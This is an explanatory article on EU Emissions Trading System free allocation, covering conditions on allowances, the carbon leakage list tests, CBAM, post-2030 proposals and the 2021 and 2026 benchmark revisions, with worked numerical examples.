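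The remaining work is mostly cheap and pays for itself within three years. If companies behaved as the opportunity-cost argument predicts, they would already have done most of it, but legislators seem to have doubted that they had. A plant that does the work late can get its allowances back after verification, so owners still have a reason to act after missing the deadline.

The other condition applies to a plant if one of its products had an emission intensity above the 80th percentile of the benchmark curve in 2016-2017, meaning that roughly four-fifths of sub-installations making that product were cleaner. On the twenty-plant curve, those would be plants 17 to 20. Products that account for no more than 20 percent of a plant's free allowances don't count.

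To avoid the cut, these plants had to submit a climate-neutrality plan by about the end of May 2024 and must meet its targets and milestones, which verifiers check for 2025 and every five years after that. The authorities publish the plans, but companies can ask them to leave out commercially sensitive parts.

A plant can therefore stay among the dirtiest on its curve and keep its full allocation if it makes the progress it promised. Because the data were old, a plant that had cleaned up by 2024 still had to write a plan, while one that had become dirtier since 2017 might not have had to.

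The Commission holds the data for the whole curve, so in late 2023 it sent Germany a list of plants it considered above the threshold. Two chemical companies, Ineos and Dow, submitted plans for their plants but went to court to challenge the Commission's right to name those plants. Boursorama's *Marché du carbone* reported that on 2 December 2026 EU judges annulled the decision for those plants, because no legal provision allowed the Commission to identify them in a way that bound national authorities. Euronews' *EU court limits Brussels’ authority over industrial carbon allowances* (2026) noted that this gives national authorities more say in which plants face the conditions. They will presumably still need the Commission's figures, because one country's plants are only part of an EU-wide curve.

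According to The Brussels Times' *EU strikes carbon deal giving energy-intensive sectors millions in free allowances*, authorities had withheld 28 million allowances from plants that missed conditions such as energy audits or climate-neutrality plans. If each of those plants lost exactly 20 percent, together they would otherwise have received about 140 million. A provisional deal between governments and the Parliament in November 2026 would return the 28 million to industry by putting them towards larger allocations for plants that use the heat and fuel benchmarks.

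## Which sectors were exempted because of carbon leakage?

The Commission's carbon leakage list names the sectors it considers at risk of moving production abroad, and factories making listed products receive all the allowances they are due under the benchmarks. Suppose a factory that makes concentrated tomato puree and one that bottles fruit run identical gas boilers, and each is due 10,000 allowances a year under the heat benchmark. The puree factory receives all 10,000 because its product is listed. The fruit factory received 3,000 in 2026 and will receive none in 2030. López Hernández explains that the Commission can list a single product even when its sector is not at risk, and gives tomato puree as one example.

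### What a place on the list is worth

Sectors on the carbon leakage list keep 100 percent of the benchmark amount and are exempt from the phase-out for other sectors. When legislators revised the directive in 2009, they intended the rate for unlisted sectors to reach zero in 2027. The rate fell from 80 to 30 percent during Phase 3, but the 2018 revision held it at 30 percent until 2026 and postponed the end date to 2030.

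Article 10b of the directive requires the remaining 30 percent to fall "by equal amounts" after 2026, so each step is 7.5 points. A table in López Hernández's briefing shows the drop to 22.5 percent in 2026, a year too early, although the text beside it keeps the rate at 30 percent until 2026. The table below follows the directive, and its last column is for goods covered by CBAM, the carbon charge on imports.

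| Year | Not on the list | On the list | On the list and covered by CBAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 30 percent | 100 percent | 97.5 percent |
| 2027 | 22.5 percent | 100 percent | 95 percent |
| 2028 | 15 percent | 100 percent | 90 percent |
| 2029 | 7.5 percent | 100 percent | 77.5 percent |
| 2030 | none | 100 percent | 51.5 percent |

District heating is an exception and stays at 30 percent. From 2026, a heating company can get another 30 percent if it invests at least the value of those extra allowances in cutting its emissions.

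The phase-out affects very little of industry. According to the European Court of Auditors, the Commission substantially cut the number of listed sectors for Phase 4, but those that remained still produced 94 percent of industrial emissions. If benchmark amounts are roughly proportional to emissions, the phase-out will remove less than 2 percent of industry's free allowances, because unlisted sectors receive 30 percent of their benchmark amounts.

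The European Commission puts the value of free allocation since 2013 at €255 billion, slightly less than the auctions raised.

### How a sector got onto the list

In Phase 3 the Commission used two measures. One was carbon cost, meaning what the sector would pay for allowances and for dearer electricity, as a share of its gross value added (roughly, its sales minus the materials, energy and services it buys in). The other was trade intensity, which shows how much of the market is open to foreign competition:

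trade intensity = (exports + imports) / (turnover + imports)

Exports and imports here mean trade with countries outside the EU. A sector qualified if it met any one of three conditions:

- carbon cost of at least 5 percent of value added, and trade intensity above 10 percent
- carbon cost of at least 30 percent, whatever its trade
- trade intensity above 30 percent, whatever its carbon cost

The Commission could also add a sector that narrowly missed the thresholds, after looking at factors such as its profit margins and how much further its plants could cut emissions.

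For Phase 4, legislators replaced the three conditions with a single score. The Commission multiplies a sector's trade intensity by its emissions in kilograms of carbon dioxide per euro of value added, and lists the sector if the result is above 0.2. (EU texts also call the second figure "emission intensity", but here it means emissions per euro, not per tonne of product.) A sector that scores between 0.15 and 0.2 can be listed after a closer assessment.

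Here are both tests for two sectors. The figures are invented, but the cement column is not far from the real industry's proportions.

| | Hand tools | Cement |
|---|---|---|
| Turnover | €8 billion | €9.5 billion |
| Imports and exports | €2 billion each | €0.5 billion each |
| Value added | €3 billion | €3 billion |
| Emissions, including those from its electricity | 0.6 million tonnes | 60 million tonnes |
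| Trade intensity | 4 / 10 = 40 percent | 1 / 10 = 10 percent |
| Carbon cost at €30 a tonne | €18 million, or 0.6 percent of value added | €1.8 billion, or 60 percent of value added |
| Phase 3 result | listed, on trade alone | listed, on cost alone |
| Emissions per euro of value added | 0.2 kg | 20 kg |
| Phase 4 result | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, not listed | 0.1 × 20 = 2.0, listed |

The toolmakers received free allowances for 100 percent of their benchmark amount in Phase 3, although paying for every tonne would have cost them less than one percent of value added. A cost that small would not plausibly make a company move a factory abroad. Most sectors on the Phase 3 list qualified through trade alone. Sectors can no longer do so because the test now multiplies trade intensity by emissions intensity, and a sector that emits almost nothing scores close to zero however much it trades.

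The €30 in the table is the allowance price the Commission assumed for Phase 3, and it was too high for nearly the whole period. The auditors report that allowances cost less than €3 at one point in Phase 3 and that the highest price in 2019 was €29.03. With a lower assumed price, fewer sectors would have met the cost criterion.

The Phase 4 test still has a sharp cutoff. A sector that scores 0.21 keeps 100 percent of its benchmark amount in free allowances, while one that scores 0.14 got 30 percent from 2021 and will get nothing in 2030. For a plant with a benchmark amount of 100,000 allowances, the difference was 70,000 allowances a year, or €5.6 million at €80 each.

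### Can the industry charge its customers instead?

Neither test directly measures cost pass-through, meaning whether companies can raise their prices to cover the carbon cost. A sector that can do this, as power companies can, has little reason to leave and little need for free allowances. The auditors found that the Commission had estimated pass-through rates for industrial sectors when it prepared Phase 4 but left them out of the test. This was probably because trade and emissions figures come from official statistics, whereas pass-through has to be estimated, and every industry would have disputed its estimate.

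A company can come out ahead by passing only a small share of its carbon cost on to customers. The dirtier of the two cement works from earlier emits 0.85 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of clinker and receives 0.766 allowances. At €80 an allowance, its carbon cost is €68 per tonne and its free allowances are worth about €61, which leaves it about €7 short. It breaks even if it can raise its price by €7, about a tenth of the carbon cost. If it can raise its price by half the carbon cost, it gains about €27 on every tonne it sells, at its customers' expense.

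The auditors describe such gains as a transfer from consumers to energy-intensive industries. Their argument is strongest for Phase 3, when a plant's allowances were mostly fixed. Making one more tonne of clinker then used up €68 of allowances, so an owner would want to raise the price by at least that much. Now that allocation follows production more closely, an extra tonne eventually brings in another 0.766 allowances, and competition between European producers should push the price rise down towards €7. This reduces the windfall, but it also weakens builders' incentive to use less cement.

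### The case for tiers

The EU gives every sector on its carbon leakage list free allowances at 100 percent of the benchmark. In 2020 the European Court of Auditors recommended that the Commission consider sorting the sectors that receive free allowances into highly, moderately and lightly exposed. It pointed to California and Québec, which classify industries as high, medium or low risk.

One of the stronger reasons for giving lightly exposed sectors fewer free allowances is that, when the ceiling on free allocation binds, allowances given to a sector that doesn't need them reduce what is left for one that does. Suppose plants can claim 600 million allowances and the ceiling is 540 million. Under the present rules, the correction factor would cut nearly everyone's allocation by 10 percent, including that of a steelworks facing serious foreign competition. If lightly exposed sectors held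 120 million of those claims and received half, total claims would fall to 540 million and no other sector would lose any allowances.

Tiers would also soften the cutoff at 0.2, because a sector just under a boundary would lose less than 70 percent of its allocation. But they would create more boundaries, and industries would lobby over each one.

California's experience helps the auditors less than it appears to. The state originally planned to lower the rate for its medium- and low-risk classes over time, but regulators postponed the cuts, and a 2017 law, Assembly Bill 398, set the rate for all three classes at 100 percent from 2021. California therefore shows that officials can sort industries by risk, but it offers little evidence about what happens when low-risk industries get less. It also suggests that governments find it hard to go through with the cuts.

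The Commission looked at tiers again in its 2021 impact assessment for the next revision of the directive, according to López Hernández, but legislators kept a single list and adopted CBAM.

### Did free allowances prevent leakage?

The Commission-funded study found no leakage, but free allowances may be what prevented it, so the finding doesn't show how much protection industry needed. The low carbon price may also explain the result. For much of Phase 3, even a plant that bought all its allowances would have paid a small fraction of what it would pay today. The absence of leakage at €5 or €10 is therefore weak evidence about whether it would occur at €80.

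The auditors cite a 2018 OECD study that compared companies in the EU ETS with similar companies outside it. The sectors on the list did face hard competition, but the regulated companies did relatively better than the unregulated ones, and the OECD's researchers concluded that free allowances may have more than made up for the cost of the system. This is better evidence than the absence of leakage alone, because the study had a comparison group. But it only addresses whether companies were overpaid on average, and an overpaid industry can still contain a few plants that would close without help.

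To identify those plants, Ralf Martin, Mirabelle Muûls, Laure de Preux and colleagues interviewed managers at companies in six European countries in 2009. They asked whether a carbon price would lead the companies to move production abroad or close, and how free allowances would change the answer. In *On the Empirical Content of Carbon Leakage Criteria in the EU ETS* (2014), which draws on almost 400 regulated companies, they found that the risk that managers reported rose strongly with a sector's carbon intensity but had no clear relation to its overall trade intensity, the criterion on which most sectors had qualified. The researchers suggested exempting heavily traded sectors only if they were also carbon-intensive, or counting only trade with less developed countries, and estimated that governments could raise up to €3 billion more a year from auctions this way. The Phase 4 formula moves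 partway towards the first suggestion.

Their companion paper, *Industry Compensation under Relocation Risk* (2014), proposes dividing a fixed number of free allowances by giving each additional one to the plant where it would most reduce the expected damage from relocation. If one factory would stay without any help and another would leave unless it got 50,000 allowances, an equal split wastes the first factory's share. Even a plant at high risk of leaving can be a poor use of allowances if they wouldn't keep it from going. From their interviews, the researchers estimated that a better division could cut the total risk of job losses by more than half without giving industry more allowances overall.

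These figures may be unreliable. Managers who expect their answers to influence policy have a motive to exaggerate, and people don't always do what they say they would. Exaggeration would make the estimated risk too high, however, which would strengthen the finding that industry was overcompensated. The bigger problem is that the interviews took place when allowances were far cheaper than they are now. More managers might seriously consider leaving at €80 per allowance.

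### How the border charge replaces free allowances

Under CBAM, the EU addresses leakage by charging importers for the emissions from making their goods, rather than by sparing European plants the carbon cost. The charge follows the EU allowance price and covers iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. It applies to goods imported since the start of 2026, but importers can't buy the certificates they need to pay it until February 2027.

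In 2015 the Commission called a border tax significantly less appropriate than free allocation because it might conflict with trade rules and anger other countries. According to the auditors, the Commission changed its position with the European Green Deal, its 2019 climate programme.

As long as EU plants get some free allowances, the charge on importers has to be reduced to match, or foreign producers would pay more than European ones. Suppose a tonne of clinker causes 0.85 tonnes of emissions wherever it is made, an allowance costs €80, and the benchmark stays at 0.766 allowances per tonne. In 2026, when the CBAM factor is 97.5 percent, a European plant gets about 0.747 free allowances per tonne and pays for the remaining 0.103, or about €8. The importer should pay about the same. In 2030 both would pay about €36, and in 2034, when free allocation for these goods ends, both would pay the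 full €68. More than a third of the reduction in the CBAM factor comes in 2029 and 2030, and the factor then falls to 39 percent in 2031, 26.5 percent in 2032 and 14 percent in 2033.

This protects sales within Europe but not exports. A Spanish company that ships cement to Morocco will pay €68 a tonne in 2034, while its competitors there may pay nothing. The auditors pointed out this gap in 2020. According to a legislative text published by the Council of the EU, some risk of leakage may remain for certain goods as free allocation ends.

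Refineries, glass, ceramics, paper and most chemicals are outside CBAM. They stay at 100 percent, although the list itself is valid only until 2030.

### What the Commission proposed for the years after 2030

In July 2026 the Commission proposed keeping the carbon leakage list until 2040 without updating it, arguing that this would spare operators the paperwork of a new assessment. The Commission adopted the list in 2019, so by 2040 free allocation would depend on a 21-year-old view of which industries face foreign competition. The list would still include sectors whose trade had collapsed, and would presumably leave out any that had become exposed since 2019.

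Carrying the list over also means that it still has no tiers. The nearest thing to them is in the provisional deal of November 2026 on the heat and fuel benchmarks. According to The Brussels Times, the deal also sets aside 5 million allowances for "highly exposed" sectors between 2026 and 2030, or about a million a year.

The larger change is that companies would have to invest to receive their free allowances. "Free allocation does not mean free cash," said Wopke Hoekstra, the climate commissioner (S&P Global, 2026). The Commission argues that in sectors such as steel, cement and chemicals, free allocation "has not been conducive to driving transformational change."

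From 2031, a plant would need an investment plan checked by an independent verifier and approved by the national authority to receive 80 percent of its free allowances, in yearly instalments. To get the other 20 percent, its owner would have to spend an amount equal to the value of the whole five-year allocation on decarbonising in the EU, and show that emissions had fallen significantly as a result. The Commission would define "significant" later. These rules would replace the conditions on energy audits and climate-neutrality plans.

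For a plant due 700,000 allowances a year, the five-year total is 3.5 million, worth €280 million at €80 each. The owner would have to invest the same amount, though running costs count towards it as well as capital spending, which makes it easier to reach. An owner who submits a plan and then abandons it seems to lose only the last fifth of the allowances, worth €56 million, unless the final law adds another penalty. Going ahead would then make sense only if the investment was worth at least €224 million to the company by itself. That could be enough to bring about projects that nearly pay off already, but a steelmaker considering a hydrogen furnace that loses a lot of money would probably give up the last fifth.

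The Commission would exempt the most efficient ten percent of installations, which set the benchmark values, along with plants that emit little or nothing and small plants that stay in the system voluntarily. Companies could pool their obligations, so that one plant could invest on behalf of others, including plants in other countries. Plants that win support from the EU's decarbonisation funds would not need a plan.

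Another clause targets leakage. According to HSF Kramer's *EU ETS review* (2026), operators would have to return allowances if they relocate or transfer the activities those allowances cover outside the EU. At present, a plant that closes only stops receiving new allowances. Free allocation has so far paid companies to stay, and the clause would also charge them for leaving, which costs the public nothing for companies that would have stayed anyway. The clause may be hard to enforce, since a company can run down a European plant over several years and expand elsewhere without moving anything.

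The investment condition works against the original purpose of the list, which was to keep companies in Europe by offsetting their carbon costs. If a steelmaker must spend as much as its allowances are worth on projects it would not otherwise have chosen, less of their value is left to offset those costs. In the Commission's consultation, industry wanted free allocation to continue, while most of the support for the condition came from energy companies and civil society.

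The Commission also wants to slow the phase-out for CBAM goods. From 2028 it would give back 15 percent of the free allocation that the CBAM factor removes, and free allocation would continue until the end of 2037. If the 15 percent applies to each year's loss, a cement works would receive about 59 percent of its benchmark amount in 2030 instead of 51.5 percent.

The Parliament and the national governments must both agree to the proposal. Environment ministers discussed it in Dublin a week after it came out, and three diplomats said the conditions on free allowances were becoming the ministers' biggest disagreement (Makuch, 2026, *EU countries clash over free carbon permits in ETS overhaul*). By 17 November, the governments seemed to be moving towards a weaker reform, judging by Euronews' *EU climate ambitions under threat as carbon market reform is softened* (2026).

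Ireland, which chairs the Council in the second half of 2026, has proposed phasing out free allowances more slowly than the current timetable requires. According to Ecoblog's *Revisione ETS permessi gratuiti* (2026), published on 29 November, Ireland was aiming for a political agreement among the governments at the December meeting of environment ministers, but they still disagreed. Even if the governments reached a common position, they would have to negotiate the final text with the Parliament. The Council, Parliament and Commission are aiming for the first quarter of 2027. The percentages in the present directive apply until a new law passes.

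## How were the benchmark values revised for 2021 and 2026?

The benchmark values change, as do the leakage rules. For Phase 4, the directive requires the Commission to update all 54 of the 2011 values twice. Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/447 set the values for 2021-2025, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1412* (2026) set those for 2026-2030.

### The revision formula

The Commission measures how far the best plants have moved since 2007-2008, turns that into a yearly rate, keeps the rate within legal bounds and projects it forward:

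*r* = (1 − *A* / *B₀*) / *n*

*B* = *B₀* × (1 − *r* × *m*)

*B₀* is the Phase 3 benchmark value, *A* is the new top-ten-percent average, *n* is the number of years between 2007-2008 and the new data, and *r* is the annual reduction rate. If *r* falls outside the bounds, the Commission uses the nearest bound. It applies the rate over *m* years to get the new value, *B*.

| | 2021-2025 values | 2026-2030 values |
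|---|---|---|
| Data years for *A* | 2016-2017 | 2021-2022 |
| *n* | 9 years | 14 years |
| Bounds on *r* | 0.2 to 1.6 percent | 0.3 to 2.5 percent |
| *m* | 15 years | 20 years |
| Smallest and largest total cut | 3 and 24 percent | 6 and 50 percent |

The annual reduction rate is a percentage of the Phase 3 value, so the yearly cuts add up without compounding, and 1.6 percent a year for 15 years is a 24 percent cut. The 2026 revision also starts from the Phase 3 value, not the 2021 value. A benchmark can therefore be higher in 2026 than in 2021, even though the directive requires a total cut of at least 6 percent from the Phase 3 value.

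Both revisions project progress six years beyond their data, to about the middle of the five-year period. This is equivalent to subtracting six more years of progress, at the same pace, from the best plants' measured average. Unless a bound changes the result, any product whose best plants have improved gets a benchmark below their average, and a plant exactly at that average has to buy some allowances.

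Here are the results for three products. The rates for the later data follow from the formula.

| | Refinery products | Coke | Hot metal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 3 value | 0.0295 | 0.286 | 1.328 |
| Top-ten-percent average, 2016-2017 | 0.0255 | 0.144 | 1.331 |
| Measured yearly cut | 1.51 percent | 5.52 percent | none (a slight rise) |
| Yearly cut applied | 1.51 percent | 1.6 percent | 0.2 percent |
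| **Value for 2021-2025** | 0.0228 | 0.217 | 1.288 |
| Top-ten-percent average, 2021-2022 | 0.0251 | 0.132 | 1.360 |
| Measured yearly cut | 1.07 percent | 3.85 percent | none (a rise) |
| Yearly cut applied | 1.07 percent | 2.5 percent | 0.3 percent |
| **Value for 2026-2030** | 0.0232 | 0.143 | 1.248 |

### Why the refinery value went up again

In 2016-2017 the best refineries' average was 13.6 percent below the Phase 3 value. That is a reduction of 1.51 percent a year, which is within the bounds, so the Commission applied that rate over 15 years and lowered the value to 0.0228.

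The best refineries then improved more slowly. In 2021-2022 their average emissions were 14.9 percent below the Phase 3 value, a fall of 1.07 percent a year over 14 years. Extending that rate to 20 years gives a reduction of 21.3 percent, so the 2026 benchmark is 0.0295 × 0.787 = 0.0232. This is almost 2 percent higher than the 2021 benchmark, because the 2021 revision was based on faster progress than the best refineries made. For a refinery with a yearly output of 40 million CO2 weighted tonnes, roughly the EU average, the increase adds 16,000 free allowances a year, worth €1.3 million at €80 each. A refinery that emits 0.0251 tonnes of CO2 per CO2 weighted tonne, the average of the best refineries, still gets only 92 percent of the allowances it needs.

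For 14 products, the Commission set the 2021 benchmark values by extending measured rates of improvement, so those values were forecasts. In eight of the 14, including aluminium, float glass and plasterboard, the best plants' average in 2021-2022 was still above the projected value. This comparison is a little harsh, because the projections were for 2022-2023, a year later. The forecast for grey cement clinker was nearly exact, at 0.693 against a measured average of 0.689, while the best iron foundries did much better than projected. Errors in both directions are not surprising, because drawing a straight line through two points is a crude way to forecast.

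Nine of the 54 values rose in 2026. Two of them, for aromatics (chemicals such as benzene) and synthesis gas, rose only because the directive ties them to the refinery rate. The directive also tied the hydrogen value to that rate in 2021, but legislators ended the link in 2023, and the value then rose by 17 percent. The soda ash value rose by 49 percent because the rules changed which of its emissions count.

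### Coke and the ceiling on cuts

The Phase 3 value for coke, 0.286, came from the technical literature. When the Commission obtained verified data, the best tenth of the 33 coke plants averaged 0.144, about half as much. The measured rate of 5.52 percent a year would have cut the value by 83 percent over 15 years, to 0.049, about a third of that average. The ceiling of 1.6 percent a year limited the cut to 24 percent and left the value at 0.217, about 50 percent above the best plants' average.

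The annual reduction rate needs some ceiling, if only to keep benchmarks from falling below zero. In three pulp benchmarks, the best tenth of installations emitted nothing that the system counts, which gives a reduction rate of 11.11 percent a year. Over 15 years, that rate would cut the benchmarks by 167 percent.

The median coke plant emitted 0.237 tonnes per tonne in 2016-2017, according to the European Commission. At least 17 of the 33 plants were therefore cleaner than the Phase 3 value. Before the correction factor, a benchmark meant to represent the best tenth would have given most plants enough free allowances to cover all their emissions. The new value of 0.217 was below the median, so fewer than half of the plants would have beaten it at their 2016-2017 emissions.

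By 2021-2022 the best plants' average had fallen to 0.132. The ceiling on cuts applied again, but it was now 50 percent in total, which gives a coke value of 0.143. It took two revisions and a higher ceiling to bring the value this close to the best plants' average, and it is still about 8 percent above it. A coke plant with a historical activity level of one million tonnes was due 286,000 allowances a year under the Phase 3 value and is now due 143,000, before any other factor applies.

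Once a product is at the ceiling, small errors in the data no longer affect its benchmark. The coke value for 2021-2025 would have been 0.217 for any top-ten-percent average below about 0.245, so a small mistake by one of the best plants would not have changed anyone's allowances.

### Hot metal and the minimum cut

The best hot metal plants averaged 1.331 in 2016-2017, against a Phase 3 value of 1.328, so the data showed no progress. The value still fell by 3 percent, to 1.288, because legislators had fixed the hot metal reduction rate at 0.2 percent a year for 2021-2025, which is also the minimum for every other product.

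The median plant emitted 1.443, so it needed 12 percent more allowances than the new value of 1.288 provided. At most two plants can have emitted less than 1.288, and possibly none did, because the best tenth of the 25 plants the Commission counted was two or three plants, and those averaged 1.331.

In 2021-2022 the best plants' average was higher still, at 1.360. The minimum reduction was now 0.3 percent a year, or 6 percent in total, so the benchmark fell to 1.248. A steelworks that makes four million tonnes of hot metal a year at 1.360 would have to buy 448,000 allowances, worth about €36 million at €80 each, before the CBAM factor reduces its free allocation further.

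The minimum cut is based on the assumption that every industry can improve a little. But blast furnaces need carbon from coke to remove the oxygen from iron ore, and a well-run furnace can't use much less. Steelmakers can also use direct reduction, which removes the oxygen with natural gas or hydrogen and emits much less. Since the 2024 changes, the hot metal benchmark has covered plants that use this process, but under the directive the Commission must leave them out when it calculates the best plants' average.

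The exclusion matters a great deal because the curve is so short. Suppose two direct reduction plants emitted 0.6 tonnes per tonne. Counting them would lower the average enough to cut the benchmark to 0.664, the lowest value the limit on reductions allows, and every blast furnace would lose nearly half its free allowances. Excluding them protects existing steelworks and rewards companies that switch to direct reduction, since they still receive 1.248 allowances per tonne (less the CBAM reduction) and can sell what they don't need. But the benchmark no longer reflects the cleanest plants that receive it.

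### How often a bound decided the value

The table counts what determined each of the 54 values. The allowances are the preliminary free allocation for 2021.

| What determined the value | Benchmarks, 2021-2025 | Their allowances in 2021 | Benchmarks, 2026-2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on cuts | 31 | 178 million | 22 |
| Minimum cut | 6 | 160 million | 5 |
| Refinery rate | 3 | 7 million | 2 |
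| Product's own measured rate | 14 | 203 million | 25 |

In 2021 legal bounds determined 37 benchmark values, and the best plants' measured progress in their own product determined only 14. Those 14 accounted for 37 percent of the allowances because they included refineries and grey cement. The number determined by measured progress rose to 25 in 2026, mainly because the bounds were further apart. A product reached the upper bound in 2021 if its best plants were more than 14.4 percent below the Phase 3 value, and in 2026 if they were more than 35 percent below it. Heat, fuel and most of the paper benchmarks reached the upper bound both times.

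The formula also creates a small incentive to delay cutting emissions. The data years for the 2021 revision were over before legislators chose them, but the 2018 revision of the directive also named 2021 and 2022 as the data years for 2026. Suppose a company owns one of two plants that set an average, and could cut its emission intensity by 0.10 from the start of 2021. The average would fall by 0.05, and the 2026-2030 value by 0.05 × 20 / 14, or about 0.07 allowances per tonne. If the company waits until 2023, it loses 0.10 allowances per tonne in each of two years, or 0.20 in total. But it receives about 0.07 more per tonne in each year from 2026 to 2030, or about 0.36 in total. Waiting leaves the company better off, especially if it owns other plants making the same product.

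This applies only to plants in the best tenth, and only if the value isn't set by a bound. Companies couldn't be sure in advance that either condition would hold, although the Commission's published curves let each owner see roughly where its plant stood. None of this shows that any company delayed a project.

### Checking the data

The data for the revisions came from the verified reports that plants must file to claim free allowances, whereas the first benchmarks relied on figures submitted voluntarily. National authorities sent in this data by 30 September 2019 and again by 30 September 2024.

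The Commission checked the 2019 data for completeness and consistency, partly with automated tools, and asked national authorities for corrections. It then selected around 300 plants to examine more closely. It says it chose them by risk, based on how likely each was to set a benchmark value, how many free allowances it received and how its national authority had examined the figures. For each plant, it obtained the data report, the verifier's report and the plan describing how the plant measures its emissions.

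The Commission's 300 checks covered a small share of all the plants, but most plants have no influence on a benchmark value. The 52 product curves together contained about 2,700 sub-installations, so their best tenths came to about 270. The Commission could therefore have examined nearly every plant that influenced a product benchmark, although it chose some of the 300 for other reasons. The same is not true for heat, because the best tenth of the heat curve alone contained about 635 sub-installations.

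The Commission also left off the curves some plants that buy or sell half-finished products, because it could not work out from their reports how much of their emissions belonged to the benchmark. In 2021 it dropped 8 of 90 refineries, 3 of 28 hot metal plants and 5 of 35 ammonia plants. For sintered dolime, a heat-resistant material made from dolomite, it kept four of six plants, so a single plant probably set the average. The reason for these exclusions is sensible, but on a curve with few plants they could have removed the one that would have lowered the benchmark.

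For the 2024 data, the European Commission repeated the general checks and held technical meetings with industry, but it did not report a number of detailed checks. It left out small plants that governments had withdrawn from the system and ignored earlier figures for plants that joined in 2024.

Some accounting assumptions changed between the two revisions. When a plant bought heat and it was unclear exactly how it had been produced, the Commission assumed 53.3 tonnes of CO2 per terajoule for the 2021 revision and 40.5 for the 2026 revision. For a paper mill that buys five terajoules of such heat per 1,000 tonnes of paper, this would have added 0.27 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of paper in the first revision and 0.20 in the second. The average emission intensity for a product can therefore fall slightly even if no plant cuts its emissions.

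### The dispute over the 2026 values

Industry and several governments tried to stop the 2026 revision before the Commission had published a draft. In February 2026, energy-intensive industries asked the Commission to suspend further cuts to the benchmarks. Italy wanted to freeze the 2021-2025 values until the whole directive had been revised, and López Hernández reports that Czechia, Greece, Poland and Romania made the same request in May. The Commission could hardly have agreed to a freeze on its own, because the directive requires new values for 2026-2030. A freeze would also have blocked the increases due for refineries and some other products.

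The heat and fuel benchmarks were the main complaint. Argus' *EU ETS benchmarks largely unchanged in latest update* (2026), which covers the draft values of 30 April, put heat at 31.2 and fuel at 28.1 allowances per terajoule, both 34 percent below their 2021-2025 levels. Energy-intensive companies had asked in April for both values to stay unchanged or to fall by only the minimum 0.3 percent a year. Taken literally, the second request would have raised the heat value from 47.3 to 58.6, because the formula applies the annual reduction to the Phase 3 value. Spain's industry minister complained of a lack of transparency and suggested separate heat values for different temperature ranges. Estonia, France, Germany and Spain later called for a separate law on heat and fuel, backdated to January 2026.

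Environmental groups criticized the draft from the opposite direction, mostly over electricity. For the 14 products that plants can make with either fuel or electricity, the Commission stopped deducting the electricity share from each plant's allowances after 2025 but kept electricity in the benchmarks. The European Commission's *Commission presents updated EU Emissions Trading System benchmarks for consultation* (2026), published on 11 May, puts the effect at around €4 billion over the five years and gives encouraging electrification as the reason. Under these rules, a plant that replaces a gas furnace with an electric one emits less on site but keeps its allowances.

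Carbon Market Watch, a campaign group in Brussels, supported the update and opposed a freeze. But its consultation response, *Implementing act updating benchmark values for free allocation of emission allowances* (2026), described the draft as progressively watered down. The group objected that many plants already receive state aid for the carbon cost in their electricity bills, so free allowances for the same emissions would pay them twice. It also argued that the grey clinker benchmark and the special treatment of hot metal do not account for existing cleaner technologies, and so favour companies that use the old ones.

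The objection about double payment seems right for plants that get both payments, and the Commission's reason doesn't answer it. The sum is modest, though. At €80 an allowance, €4 billion is 50 million allowances, or 10 million a year, while Carbon Market Watch itself puts the free allowances handed out in 2024 at nearly 500 million. The two sides also used different baselines. The €4 billion is the gain compared with benchmarks that leave out electricity, while López Hernández expects free allocation in 2026 to be more than 16 percent lower on average than in 2021.

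National officials voted on the draft in the Climate Change Committee on 15 June. Seventeen countries voted in favour, five voted against and five abstained. Makuch (2026), in *EU countries back controversial ETS benchmark update after concessions*, reported that the Commission had won some of that support by promising to review its benchmark method and give industry more free allowances. The Commission adopted Regulation 2026/1412 on 26 June, with a commitment in the recitals to propose larger allocations under the heat and fuel benchmarks.

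### The proposal on heat and fuel

The Commission followed through on this on 17 July with its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), procedure 2026/0211(COD). The proposal changes only the ceiling on the annual reduction rate for heat and fuel, and keeps the data, the reference years and the formula. If the ceiling for heat were 2 percent a year instead of 2.5, for instance, the total cut would be 40 percent and the value would be 37.4 instead of 31.2.

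The proposal doesn't give a figure for the new ceiling. According to the European Parliament's *EU Emissions Trading System*, a summary of the file, the Commission would choose the rate that uses up the about 80 million free allowances still available for 2026-2030 without triggering the correction factor. The heat and fuel values would then depend on how many allowances are left over, not on how the best plants perform. In practice, the best plants' performance hasn't affected these values since 2021, because both have been at the ceiling throughout.

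The new values would apply from 2027. To make up for 2026, the Commission would use two of the five years' worth of extra allowances, or 40 percent, in 2027.

Governments and the Parliament mostly argued about the number of allowances. In September, the governments backed 88 million that were already available, plus 33 million that authorities had withheld from plants that missed the conditions. The Brussels Times' *EU backs €6b savings for energy sector, but at emissions cost* reports the Commission's estimate that the 88 million would save companies about €6 billion. The Parliament's environment committee wanted to add only 11 million to the 88 million, according to iEnergeia.gr's *Ευρωπαϊκή βιομηχανία*. The full Parliament passed its version on 22 October by 474 votes to 82, with 28 abstentions. Votemap's *Free emission allowances for industry 2026–2030* records that the Greens and the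 Left supported a failed motion to reject the proposal.

The two sides reached a provisional deal on 12 November for about 121 million allowances, the same total as in the governments' opening position. The total combines the 88 million with 28 million withheld allowances and the 5 million for highly exposed sectors. Heat and fuel accounted for about 116 million free allowances in 2021. If plants' activity had not changed since, a 34 percent cut would remove about 197 million over five years, and the deal would restore roughly three-fifths of that.

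The deal is not yet law. Infobae's *La UE acuerda aumentar en 120 millones los derechos gratuitos de emisión* (2026) reports that the Council and the Parliament must both endorse it, then formally adopt it once lawyers and translators have checked the text. The Commission can set the new values only after that. Until it does, the heat benchmark stays at 31.2 and the fuel benchmark at 28.1.

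## Why do some benchmarks not show what the best plants achieve?

The heat benchmark is 31.2 allowances per terajoule, but the best tenth of heat users averaged only 7.2 tonnes per terajoule in 2021-2022. The benchmark is higher because there was a limit on how far it could be cut. That limit doesn't explain why the average was so low, at less than an eighth of what an efficient gas boiler emits.

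Several other measured averages are also unlikely to reflect what the best plants achieve. Some are lower than the technology allows, and others changed more in five years than rebuilding plants could explain.

| | Top-ten-percent average, 2016-2017 | Top-ten-percent average, 2021-2022 | Benchmark value, 2026-2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat (per terajoule) | 1.6 | 7.2 | 31.2 |
| Long-fibre kraft pulp | 0.001 | 0.046 | 0.040 |
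| Sulphite and mechanical pulp | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.010 |
| Iron ore, sintered or otherwise agglomerated | 0.163 | 0.024 | 0.086 |
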